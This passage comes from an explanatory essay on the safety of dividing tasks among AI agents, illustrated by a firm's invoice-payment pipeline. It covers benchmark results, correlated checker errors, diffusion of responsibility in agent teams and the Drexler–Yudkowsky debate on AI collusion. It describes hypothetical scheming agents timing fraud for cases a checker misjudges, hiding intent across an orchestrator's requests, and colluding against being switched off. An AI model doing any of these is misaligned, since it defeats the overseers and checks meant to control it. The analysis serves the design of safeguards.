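The supplier firm's orchestrator is a fixed program that divides the work the same way for every invoice. Nothing written on an invoice can make it skip the approver. Control over how the task is divided therefore rests with the people who wrote the program and anyone who can edit it. But the program can't adapt. If one bill covers both chairs from a supplier and repairs by another company, the program has to pass it to a person.

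A human orchestrator knows why the firm wants the work done, may notice when reasonable parts add up to something wrong, and can be held responsible for their choices. But nobody can divide thousands of tasks a day by hand, and narrow roles offer little protection if the orchestrator is dishonest, because an agent that would refuse to help with a fraud may do a small piece of it when it can't see the rest.

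An AI orchestrator can divide unfamiliar tasks quickly, but it creates several risks. It usually has to read the other agents' results, so instructions hidden in those results may reach the orchestrator, which has the most influence. A scheming orchestrator can write requests that look harmless to each agent that receives them. In terms of minimal sufficient coalitions, a payment would still need the approver's consent, but the orchestrator would control much of what the approver knows when it consents.

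A firm that needs an AI's flexibility can let it propose how to divide a task while a fixed program enforces parts of that division. The program might require that an approver handle every payment, send the original records directly to that approver, and treat a rejection as final. It could also add up related orders before applying the 10,000-dollar limit. The orchestrator could then choose how to investigate an unusual invoice, but not what evidence the approver sees.

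The orchestrator may not need to be the most capable model in the system. On a benchmark of web research, Kim and colleagues found that teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than the reverse, for models from all three companies they tested. With Anthropic's models, such a team even outperformed a team of only strong models, by 42% to 32%. That result was unusual, however. Across a set of centrally coordinated teams that mixed different models, the success rate was on average 12.6 percentage points lower than for teams of only strong models. It may therefore be possible to use a simpler model that is easier to test as the orchestrator, but doing so would probably lower the success rate.

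### Which tasks gain from division

Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT studied when a team of agents outperforms a single one. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure. Every structure used the same tools and instructions, with matched reasoning budgets.

They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigns the work and reviews the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debate each other. Hybrid teams have an orchestrator but also let the agents talk to each other. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for two of the four kinds of team.

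| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
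| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Averaged over all the benchmarks and team types, dividing the work lowered performance by 0.3%, but the effect varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent can read news about a merger while a second studies company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. None of them needs the others' results until the orchestrator combines them. Centralised teams raised the success rate on this task from 34.9% to 63.1%.

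In PlanCraft, a single agent making a stone wall looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory, and a third to craft the wall. The look-up was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work to do. The others used part of the budget on messages. On this benchmark, every kind of team did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent.

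Kim and colleagues attribute the losses partly to a team having to compress its history into messages, whereas a single agent keeps its full history in one place. An orchestrator that reviews everything can repair some of the damage, but its broad view also makes it powerful. Errors caused by forgetting or omitting earlier information affected 15.8–25.2% of cases with a single agent but 8.3% with a centralised team.

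Paying an invoice is also a sequence of steps, but splitting it between roles should hurt performance much less than it did in PlanCraft. The reader's form and the preparer's draft are short and complete, and the approver can consult the original records, so the approver needs little of the reader's reasoning.

Teams are also more expensive. A centralised team took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and achieved about a third as many successes per token, the unit of text by which AI companies usually charge. If a single agent cost ten cents per invoice, a team using tokens at this rate would add about 60 dollars a month for 300 invoices. That is a small price for protecting the firm's bank account, but roughly tripling the cost could matter a great deal to a company that spends millions on coding agents.

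The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' formula predicts about 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. Both figures are extrapolations for agents that discuss their work. A firm whose agents only pass a form from one to the next would need far fewer turns. According to *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of teams that build websites, earlier work attributed the limits of larger teams to redundant output and a lack of diversity as well as to coordination costs.

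The researchers also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. If this rule holds, the performance gains from dividing work will shrink as models improve, and separation will have to be justified more by its safety benefits. The evidence for an exact threshold is limited, though. Decentralised teams still gained 5.6% on Workbench, where a single agent scored well above the threshold, and centralised teams lost 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, where it scored below. With only six benchmarks, several of the study's statistical patterns also became uncertain when the researchers allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark.

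A more basic limitation for a firm interested in safety is that Kim and colleagues didn't divide privileges. All the agents had the same tools, so adding agents mostly duplicated authority. The study measures what a system loses when thinking and communication are split up, but not what it loses when an agent can't open a file it needs. The AgentDojo tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, which did divide the tools, come closer to measuring the second loss.

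### A million steps with one step per agent

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took division much further. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier experiments had found that leading models almost always failed with more than about six disks, because a single mistake ruins the solution.

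The researchers gave each agent one move to make. The system, called MAKER, worked as follows:

1. A program gives the agent the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The agent returns the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards the answer if it is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since such answers are more often wrong.
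4. Other copies of the agent answer the same question until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
5. The program passes the winning position to the next agent.

Suppose each answer is correct with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case for voting. If errors are independent, the chance of choosing the right move is:

chance that one step is right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵏ)

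The chance of completing a task with *s* steps is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power *s*. If an agent makes one mistake in a thousand moves and there is no voting, the chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves is practically zero. If each move is put to a vote until one answer leads by two votes, the chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three, it is 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the system solved the puzzle without error.

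Voting stays practical in long tasks because the lead an answer needs to win grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Running the models costs much more if each agent has to make many moves at once, because a vote is then useful only if the whole series of moves is correct. Under the paper's formula, with the same lead and error rate, assigning 1,000 moves to each agent would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and assigning 10,000 would multiply it by about 22,000.

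This is a large gain from division, but the task is unusually easy to divide. Every step has the same form and one correct answer to vote for, and a short description of the disks contains everything the next agent needs. The researchers supplied the strategy, so they tested only what they call execution (following a plan) and not insight (coming up with one). An ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test reliability over many steps.

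Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let AI agents decide how to divide a task. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. Further agents solved the smallest pieces and voted on how to combine the results. No single agent controlled the division, which might limit the power of an AI orchestrator. But Meyerson and colleagues describe the results only as promising. Multiplication also has a known correct answer, whereas a firm looking for a new supplier may have no clear way to tell a good division of the task from a bad one.

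They also argue that tiny steps are safer. An agent that sees very little is easier to confine and audit, and many separate agents would find it harder to collude. The steps can also run on smaller models, which may be less dangerous. These benefits are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them, because moving disks offers an agent nothing to misuse. An agent that sees one step in a million would also have difficulty noticing that the overall plan is harmful. Safety would then depend heavily on the people or agents that wrote the plan.

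### Soares's objection and Drexler's reply

Some of the work people most want from advanced AI, such as scientific research, requires insight as well as execution. In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that dividing AI into limited services would fail for such work. He argued that the designers would either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and produce services too weak to matter, or produce a service with enough general intelligence to be dangerous by itself. In the second case, they would still have to solve the whole problem of making that service safe. Soares was responding to an imaginary version of Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting Drexler's views.

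He also expected that, even if limited services could help people safely, competing undivided systems would improve faster and cause a catastrophe before the services could prevent it.

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that an AI system can have broad knowledge of the world and still work on a bounded task, and that even superintelligent systems could safely provide design and planning services. The collection of services as a whole would have general intelligence, and it would include a service that develops new ones. In his view, safety would come from the limits on each task and the difficulty of colluding, so designers wouldn't need to keep individual services unintelligent.

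Drexler argues that undivided agents would add little competitive value, because services could do the same work. He also accepts that services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that his approach reduces the problem of controlling advanced AI without solving it. He has since acknowledged that language models may make general agents more accessible than he had thought.

Current agents partly fit both positions. The supplier firm's reader probably runs on a model that could do every other job in the firm, so its role limits its access but not its intelligence. This supports Drexler's claim that general systems can fill narrow roles, but it also means that the agent in any role might be the kind Soares worries about.

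Soares's objection is much more serious for research and engineering that nobody else can check than for routine payments. Even if the executor is scheming, the payment program still blocks any transfer that lacks an approval. But if an agent designs the software that will control the firm's payments, a hidden flaw in the design could do great harm even if the agent never had access to the bank. Dividing the design among several agents helps only if someone else can understand the parts well enough to find the flaw.

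The mixed performance results also leave it unclear whether competition would discourage developers from dividing work. If most valuable work resembled PlanCraft, developers who divided it would fall behind those who used a single agent. They would have a commercial reason to divide it anyway if it resembled financial analysis, but they could do so without restricting what any agent can access.

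## When the checker shares the worker's faults

The approver can catch the preparer's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Suppose the firm returns the forty chairs before paying for them, and the supplier sends a credit note cancelling the 4,000-dollar bill. The note looks much like an invoice, with the right order number, amount and bank account. The preparer mistakes it for a bill and drafts a payment. The approver makes the same mistake and approves the payment, so the firm pays for chairs it has already returned.

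This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness. It can happen without deliberate cooperation, even when the agents are honest, have separate privileges and exchange only the draft.

### Why separate failures coincide

In 1985, two NASA researchers worked out how often this should happen. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied N-version programming, in which several programmers write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. They defined the difficulty of a case as the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both programs fail on a given case is that case's difficulty squared. Averaging over all the cases gives:

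chance that both fail = (mean failure rate)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies from case to case, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee therefore proved that separately written programs fail independently only if all cases are equally hard, which is unlikely. Keeping the programmers apart doesn't change this, because they still face the same hard cases.

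Suppose the preparer and the approver each get 10% of invoices wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of invoices. But if they get the same invoices wrong, perhaps because those invoices involve returned goods, both will be wrong on 10%.

| Invoices | Share of all invoices | Each role fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 91% | 82.81% |
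| All | 100% | 10% | 8.29% |

The variance of difficulty is 0.0729, so the formula gives 0.1² + 0.0729 = 0.0829. The firm would make about 25 wrong payments out of 300 invoices a month, instead of three. A second approver of the same kind would barely help, because all three agents would still fail together on 7.5% of invoices.

The average is even more misleading if the preparer is scheming, because the preparer chooses when to cheat. If it waits for hard invoices, it faces an approver that fails 91% of the time. Five false payments would then have a 62% chance of all getting through, compared with one in 100,000 if the approver failed on a random 10% of payments. The preparer has to know which invoices are hard for the approver, but if both run on the same model, it may only need to consider what it would approve itself. To judge how safe it is against such a preparer, the firm needs to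 know the approver's failure rate on the worst kind of invoice.

### Programs written apart that failed together

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported the experiment that made the problem of shared faults widely known. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

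Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million further tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

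Students who had never met made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can cause errors when a computer rounds the numbers. At least two checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the instructions, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. They cautioned that they had tested only one problem, and that N-version programming might still work, though less well than the theory of independent failures predicts.

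In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents used 23 models to write 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

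Voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, a group of three failed on 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. Two agents that must agree should likewise be safer than one, but the firm would be wrong to estimate the pair's failure rate by multiplying their individual rates, because the agents can share faults.

### How alike language models err

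Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they probably find some of the same things difficult. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that they agree substantially even when both are wrong. Pairs of more accurate models also had more similar errors. This weakens the hope that better models will solve the problem, though better models also make fewer errors to share.

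Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives:

effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may come from the models sharing a reading of the sentence that differs from people's. That shared reading would still matter to a firm whose staff are affected by the decisions.

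Comparing models two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of maths problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2% of problems. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, but it is consistent with a few problems being hard for every model.

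There is also some evidence that different models often make different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as checkers of work done by agents. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But these figures include wrong rejections of good work. GPT-5.4, for example, often rejected coding work for missing something optional. The firm therefore can't tell from the overall overlap how often two checkers would approve the same false invoice. The results do suggest that the amount of shared error depends heavily on the task.

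### Judging the family's own work

A checker might also be lenient towards work that resembles its own, even when it would not have made the same mistake. Researchers disagree about how common this is.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that judges were somewhat less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own model family, after allowing for answer quality and each judge's strictness.

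But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine judged their own more harshly and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the harshest on itself. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models generally prefer text written by AI models, with no detectable extra preference for their own. It also cites earlier work in which strong judges mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right.

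A firm therefore can't know in advance whether an approver will be more lenient with a preparer from the same model family. It can test this by giving the approver false drafts from several models and comparing how many it accepts from each. Removing the preparer's name from the draft is easy, but the medical study suggests it won't help much.

### When every agent leaves the problem to another

Checks can also fail because no agent treats the danger as its own responsibility. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders who each leave an emergency to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) looked for it in teams of AI agents.

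In the main experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because treatment cost $4,000 and more than a quarter of the test patients had sepsis, so the agents had to choose how many patients to put at risk to save money.

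In one arrangement, a single agent did all the work. In the basic team, a manager divided it among eight coders who couldn't talk to each other, and all nine agents ran on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

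A second task was to recommend news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, therefore poorly predicted how its teams would behave on a different task.

To find out why, the researchers had an AI model read the records of each sepsis run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and then tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Coders tended to stop once they had finished their own part, and some saw the harm but did nothing or said it was another agent's job. Developers usually want an agent to follow a narrow assignment, but in these teams that left no agent responsible for the safety of the whole program.

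The next table shows how much each of several changes improved on the basic team across the five models, and how much of each improvement the three behaviours statistically account for.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
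| Safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any file to fix a problem. This agent therefore had both a reason to test the finished program and the authority to act on the result. The group chat let agents raise concerns, but nobody had to resolve them. The chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal but didn't help Opus 4.6 at all.

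Peer review didn't reliably help either, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. This is probably because each reviewer was still approving one coder's part. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program was also unreliable, as diffusion of responsibility would predict.

The safety document worked differently. Writing down the safety requirements before the manager divided the task seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own parts, but it didn't make them test more. The lead and the document together were the most reliable combination on both tasks. On the news task, the lead alone closed only 1.5 points of a 12.4-point gap, and the three behaviours explained 16% of that gap. Even the 84% for sepsis is only suggestive, because the researchers chose each team's arrangement but did not control how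 its agents behaved.

These teams did not have strictly separate roles, since every coder could edit the shared files. Strict separation could make the problem worse, because an agent that can open only its own part can't test the whole or fix a colleague's mistake, even if it notices one. But a safety lead that can change anything is the kind of powerful agent that separation is meant to avoid.

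The supplier firm could compromise by assigning one agent to follow sample invoices from mailbox to bank, with the power to halt payments but not to make them. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this. Their closest test had coders report concerns to the manager, who could read the files but not edit them, and this wasn't reliable. However, that manager depended on coders noticing a problem first, while the firm's agent would look for problems itself.

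### Using another developer's model

The obvious remedy for shared faults is to run the approver on a different company's model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this can disappoint. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then:

chance that both accept a false claim = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

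Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs among 15 models, using simple classifiers to infer each model's judgment of a claim from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

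Suppose the preparer and the approver each accept 10% of false invoices. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% of false invoices will get past both. Using a different model as the approver, with the same accuracy but a correlation of 0.26, would cut this to 3.3%. If that model instead accepted 15% of false invoices at the same correlation, the figure would be 4.3%, slightly worse than before the change.

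Experiments with code reviewers also show how much skill matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review solutions to 116 programming problems and rewrite any they thought were wrong.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

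When Claude reviewed its own work, it fixed three solutions and broke three. The weaker outside reviewer fixed three and broke 13. The supplier firm's approver can't edit drafts, so it can't break them this way, but a weak approver could still reject many good payments.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised the share to 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from that model's ability than from its being different. Song also lacked the raw outputs for the original model's reviews.

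A firm has to keep the approver up to date as well. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) kept the checker fixed while making the model that solved the maths problems stronger. The rate at which the checker was fooled rose from 12% to 55%, because the stronger model's mistakes were subtler. If the supplier firm upgrades only the preparer, it could make fewer mistakes but catch a much smaller share of them.

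Different brand names don't guarantee different models, either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. For these reasons, a firm should choose its approver by testing candidates on false drafts from its actual preparer. A good model from another developer is still a sensible candidate, especially as a guard against scheming, because it may not share any hidden aim the preparer has.

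### Rules and people

A fixed program can help more than another model because the same invoices aren't hard for it. The firm could make the payment program refuse any payment for an order with a recorded return. Suppose this rule and a few others stop nine in ten of the wrong payments that would otherwise get through on hard invoices. In the earlier example, wrong payments would fall from 8.29% of invoices to 0.84%, whereas a second approver of the same kind would only cut them to 7.5%. *Grading the Graders* (2026) recommends this approach wherever somebody can write the requirement as a rule.

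Rules still miss problems that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, report that stricter tests reject 18.6% of the AI-written code changes that had passed a widely used benchmark's tests. They gave three Claude models 55 such changes that looked right but were wrong. Even the best reviewer setting accepted 45% of them. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so the reviewers may have been better than this result suggests. But it would be unwise to count on an AI reviewer to catch whatever the rules miss.

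People make different mistakes from models. Kohli's comparable figures for human panels were between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice those for the models. On the main dataset, the items that divided people explained only 6.8% of the model panel's shortfall from independent voting, so many of the items that models get wrong together may be easy for a person. But people share mistakes too, as Knight and Leveson's students did, and a hurried person may add little, as when testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands.

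Human attention is also scarce. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 software developers in which review time per change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. People who check only the payments on which the agents disagree will never see a mistake the agents share. The firm should have someone check a random sample of approved payments against evidence the agents didn't use, such as a call to the warehouse. With 25 wrong payments among 300, a sample of 30 would include at least one about 94% of the time, and one is enough to reveal that the agents misread credit notes. If a scheming preparer made only one false payment that month, a sample of the same size would miss it nine times in ten.

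## Would separated AI systems collude? The theoretical dispute

If the approver is willing to help, a scheming preparer doesn't have to wait for an invoice that the approver finds hard to judge. Researchers have debated since at least 2015 whether AI systems would collude like this, mostly considering future systems much smarter than people. If such systems always colluded, dividing privileges among them would protect people little better than giving one system all the privileges. Economists have modeled a similar problem, how to stop supervisors from taking bribes from the people they supervise, and found exact conditions for preventing it. But their models assume that colluders need payment and choose independently of each other, which may not be true of AI agents.

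### Drexler's conditions

Drexler argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile. He was answering an objection to using superintelligent systems to work on AI safety, which held that people couldn't trust one system's answers because it might have aims of its own, and that a second system asked to check the first would collude with it. He listed five conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and later added communication as a sixth. His 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, includes all six. He also recalls there that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, urged him to publish the idea in about 1990.

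| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | In the supplier firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many | A payment needs three agents |
| Who must join | Some are enough | Everyone | Any of the three can stop a payment |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | All the agents may run on one model |
| Communication | Free | Few, limited channels | Forms, drafts and fixed replies |
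| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, mostly hidden | 300 invoices a month |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Missing or uneven | Depends on what each agent learns about the others |

The first two conditions only make sense together, because a second approver makes theft harder only if both must approve. One critic of Drexler pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small, because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough support for a coup. But a coup doesn't need everyone's support, so the firm should count only the agents a theft can't do without. Moving the money takes three agents, or four if the auditor must also stay silent.

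If the firm uses one model throughout, its weakest point is the similarity between its systems. Drexler wants some systems to propose answers and others to criticise them, so that any single critic can expose a deception. For the firm, that would mean running the approver on another developer's model and training it to find faults in drafts. Limiting messages helps with the fourth condition, though even a narrow channel can carry a useful signal.

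Repeated interaction lets colluders build trust. If the approver accepts a false draft in March, it can see whether the preparer does something for it in April. The firm can prevent this by starting a fresh copy of each agent for every invoice, with no memory of earlier ones. Drexler notes that using a fixed model this way is already natural because it gives stable results. But an approver that reads the full payment history to look for suspicious patterns regains some of that memory.

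Collusion also requires a good deal of information. Before helping, the approver would need evidence that the preparer is scheming, that the executor will cooperate, and that the draft isn't a test. The firm can mix fake drafts into the ordinary work so that the approver can't tell which ones are real. Drexler has also suggested denying systems a shared clock, which makes it hard for them to time a joint action.

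He argues that designers would make most of these choices anyway, because competing proposals improve answers and diverse critics catch mistakes. This is only partly true of the supplier firm, which would probably find one model cheaper to test and maintain than several. An approver kept ignorant of its surroundings will also miss some frauds.

The 2025 version also describes how to organise large projects. Competing AI models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other AI systems, specialised agents carry out the steps, and others monitor the work and report to people. The supplier firm differs in one important way, which is that an AI approver makes the choice Drexler leaves to people.

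### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against Drexler in an online exchange in 2022. Suppose there are twenty systems, all much smarter than people, and each would do better if they cooperated than if they betrayed each other. A designer who expects betrayal is betting that the systems won't find a way around the circumstances the designer created. Yudkowsky thought they wouldn't need a clever trick, because each could estimate how the others were likely to reason, then cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

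If he is right, blocking messages doesn't prevent collusion, because the systems can predict each other instead of talking. Drexler had partly anticipated this in 2019. He accepted for the sake of argument that an isolated superintelligent system could infer that others like it existed. But he argued that such a system would also infer that there were systems unlike it, including adversaries and judges, and would see that deception was risky. Good prediction therefore helps colluders only if the others are willing to collude. If the firm's approver is honest, a preparer that predicts it well has a reason not to attempt collusion.

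Drexler also thought Yudkowsky hadn't addressed his actual claim, that some arrangements of systems would not collude. To refute that, a critic would have to show that every arrangement would collude, and Drexler wanted something close to a theorem before people dismissed a promising approach. He quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had written in 2015 that the case for robust collusion rested on many unstated assumptions and that nobody had yet made it explicit.

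Yudkowsky agreed that there would be no formal proof, and that a group of twenty superintelligences could exist in which one would betray the rest. He doubted that current training methods, which create systems whose inner workings people don't understand, could produce such a group. He found it plausible that weaker systems would fail to cooperate, but asked what they could do to prevent a catastrophe when stronger ones arrived a few months later.

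Drexler answered that systems with bounded tasks could still be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defences. People could use them to build strong protections before a dangerous system arrived, so that it would have little effect whatever it planned. Yudkowsky preferred a single system that thinks only about one technical subject, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. He wanted to avoid developing the ability to reason about other minds and deception, which systems need in order to police each other. The supplier firm faces a small version of this problem, since an auditor that is good at spotting hidden payments also has the knowledge to hide them.

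Drexler claims only that some arrangement would resist collusion, which is easier to defend but doesn't tell a firm whether its own arrangement would. Another participant similarly argued that people choosing between approaches need to know what is likely to work as well as what is possible. Drexler agreed that this matters, but he saw dividing work among systems as an addition to making each system trustworthy, so he didn't think people had to choose between them.

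### Would opposed goals keep agents apart?

A designer might try to give the agents conflicting goals so that they have nothing to gain from working together. Yudkowsky thought this would clearly work only if the goals were exact opposites. Two systems that want to use the world's resources for different purposes are rivals, but both lose if people switch them off. The participants in the exchange worked through an example like this one:

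| Outcome | Value to system 1 | Value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 takes control | 1 | 0 |
| System 2 takes control | 0 | 1 |
| People switch off both | 0 | 0 |

If the systems cooperate against people and then toss a coin for control, each can expect a value of 0.5. If they refuse and people switch them off, each gets 0. If their goals were exactly opposite, system 1 would value system 2's victory at −1, so the coin toss would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. System 1 therefore has a reason to prefer cooperating to being switched off unless the two systems' goals are exactly opposite.

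One participant objected that this treats people as the natural enemy of both systems. If people still have some power, a system might ally with them against the other, especially if it partly shares human aims. Several systems with different flaws might form a coalition that treats people better than any one of them would alone. Yudkowsky replied that joining such an alliance requires predicting the other members well, and that the systems could predict each other but people couldn't predict them. If people could predict the systems that well, he argued, they could negotiate with a single system and wouldn't need the elaborate arrangement.

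The supplier firm can easily give its agents conflicting jobs, for example by training the preparer to get drafts approved and the approver to catch false ones. But training rewards behaviour, and developers can't simply read off the goal it produces. A written goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, is easy to reverse, but it is much harder to be sure that a trained model has the reversed goal. So a scheming approver's official job is weak evidence that it opposes the preparer.

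### Large groups and pairs

One can accept Drexler's argument for large groups of systems and Yudkowsky's for small ones. On this view, two sufficiently capable systems would almost certainly collude in an unrestricted contest, such as a debate in which each tries to expose the other's errors to a human judge. A large group could resist collusion, but only if people designed it carefully.

The difference is plausible because each member of a pair knows whose help it needs, and no third system can expose them. The supplier firm's preparer and approver are closer to a pair than to many competing critics. Adding the executor changes little if it only sends what the approver approved.

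Designers can also choose jobs in which an AI's cleverness affects how quickly the system finds an answer but not whether the answer is correct. Suppose the firm receives one large refund from a supplier and must work out which of forty credit notes it covers. There are about a trillion combinations, so an AI's guess could save a lot of time, and an ordinary program can then add up the amounts. A bad guess wastes time, but its total won't match the refund, so colluding agents have few ways to get a wrong answer accepted. But no program can check in this way whether the firm needed a service it paid for.

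### When the worker can bribe the supervisor

The AI researchers' dispute contains few numbers. Economists have been more precise about a simpler case, in which an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) gives the example of an engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. If the owner can see all payments between the engineer and the worker, a fixed salary is enough to keep the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying.

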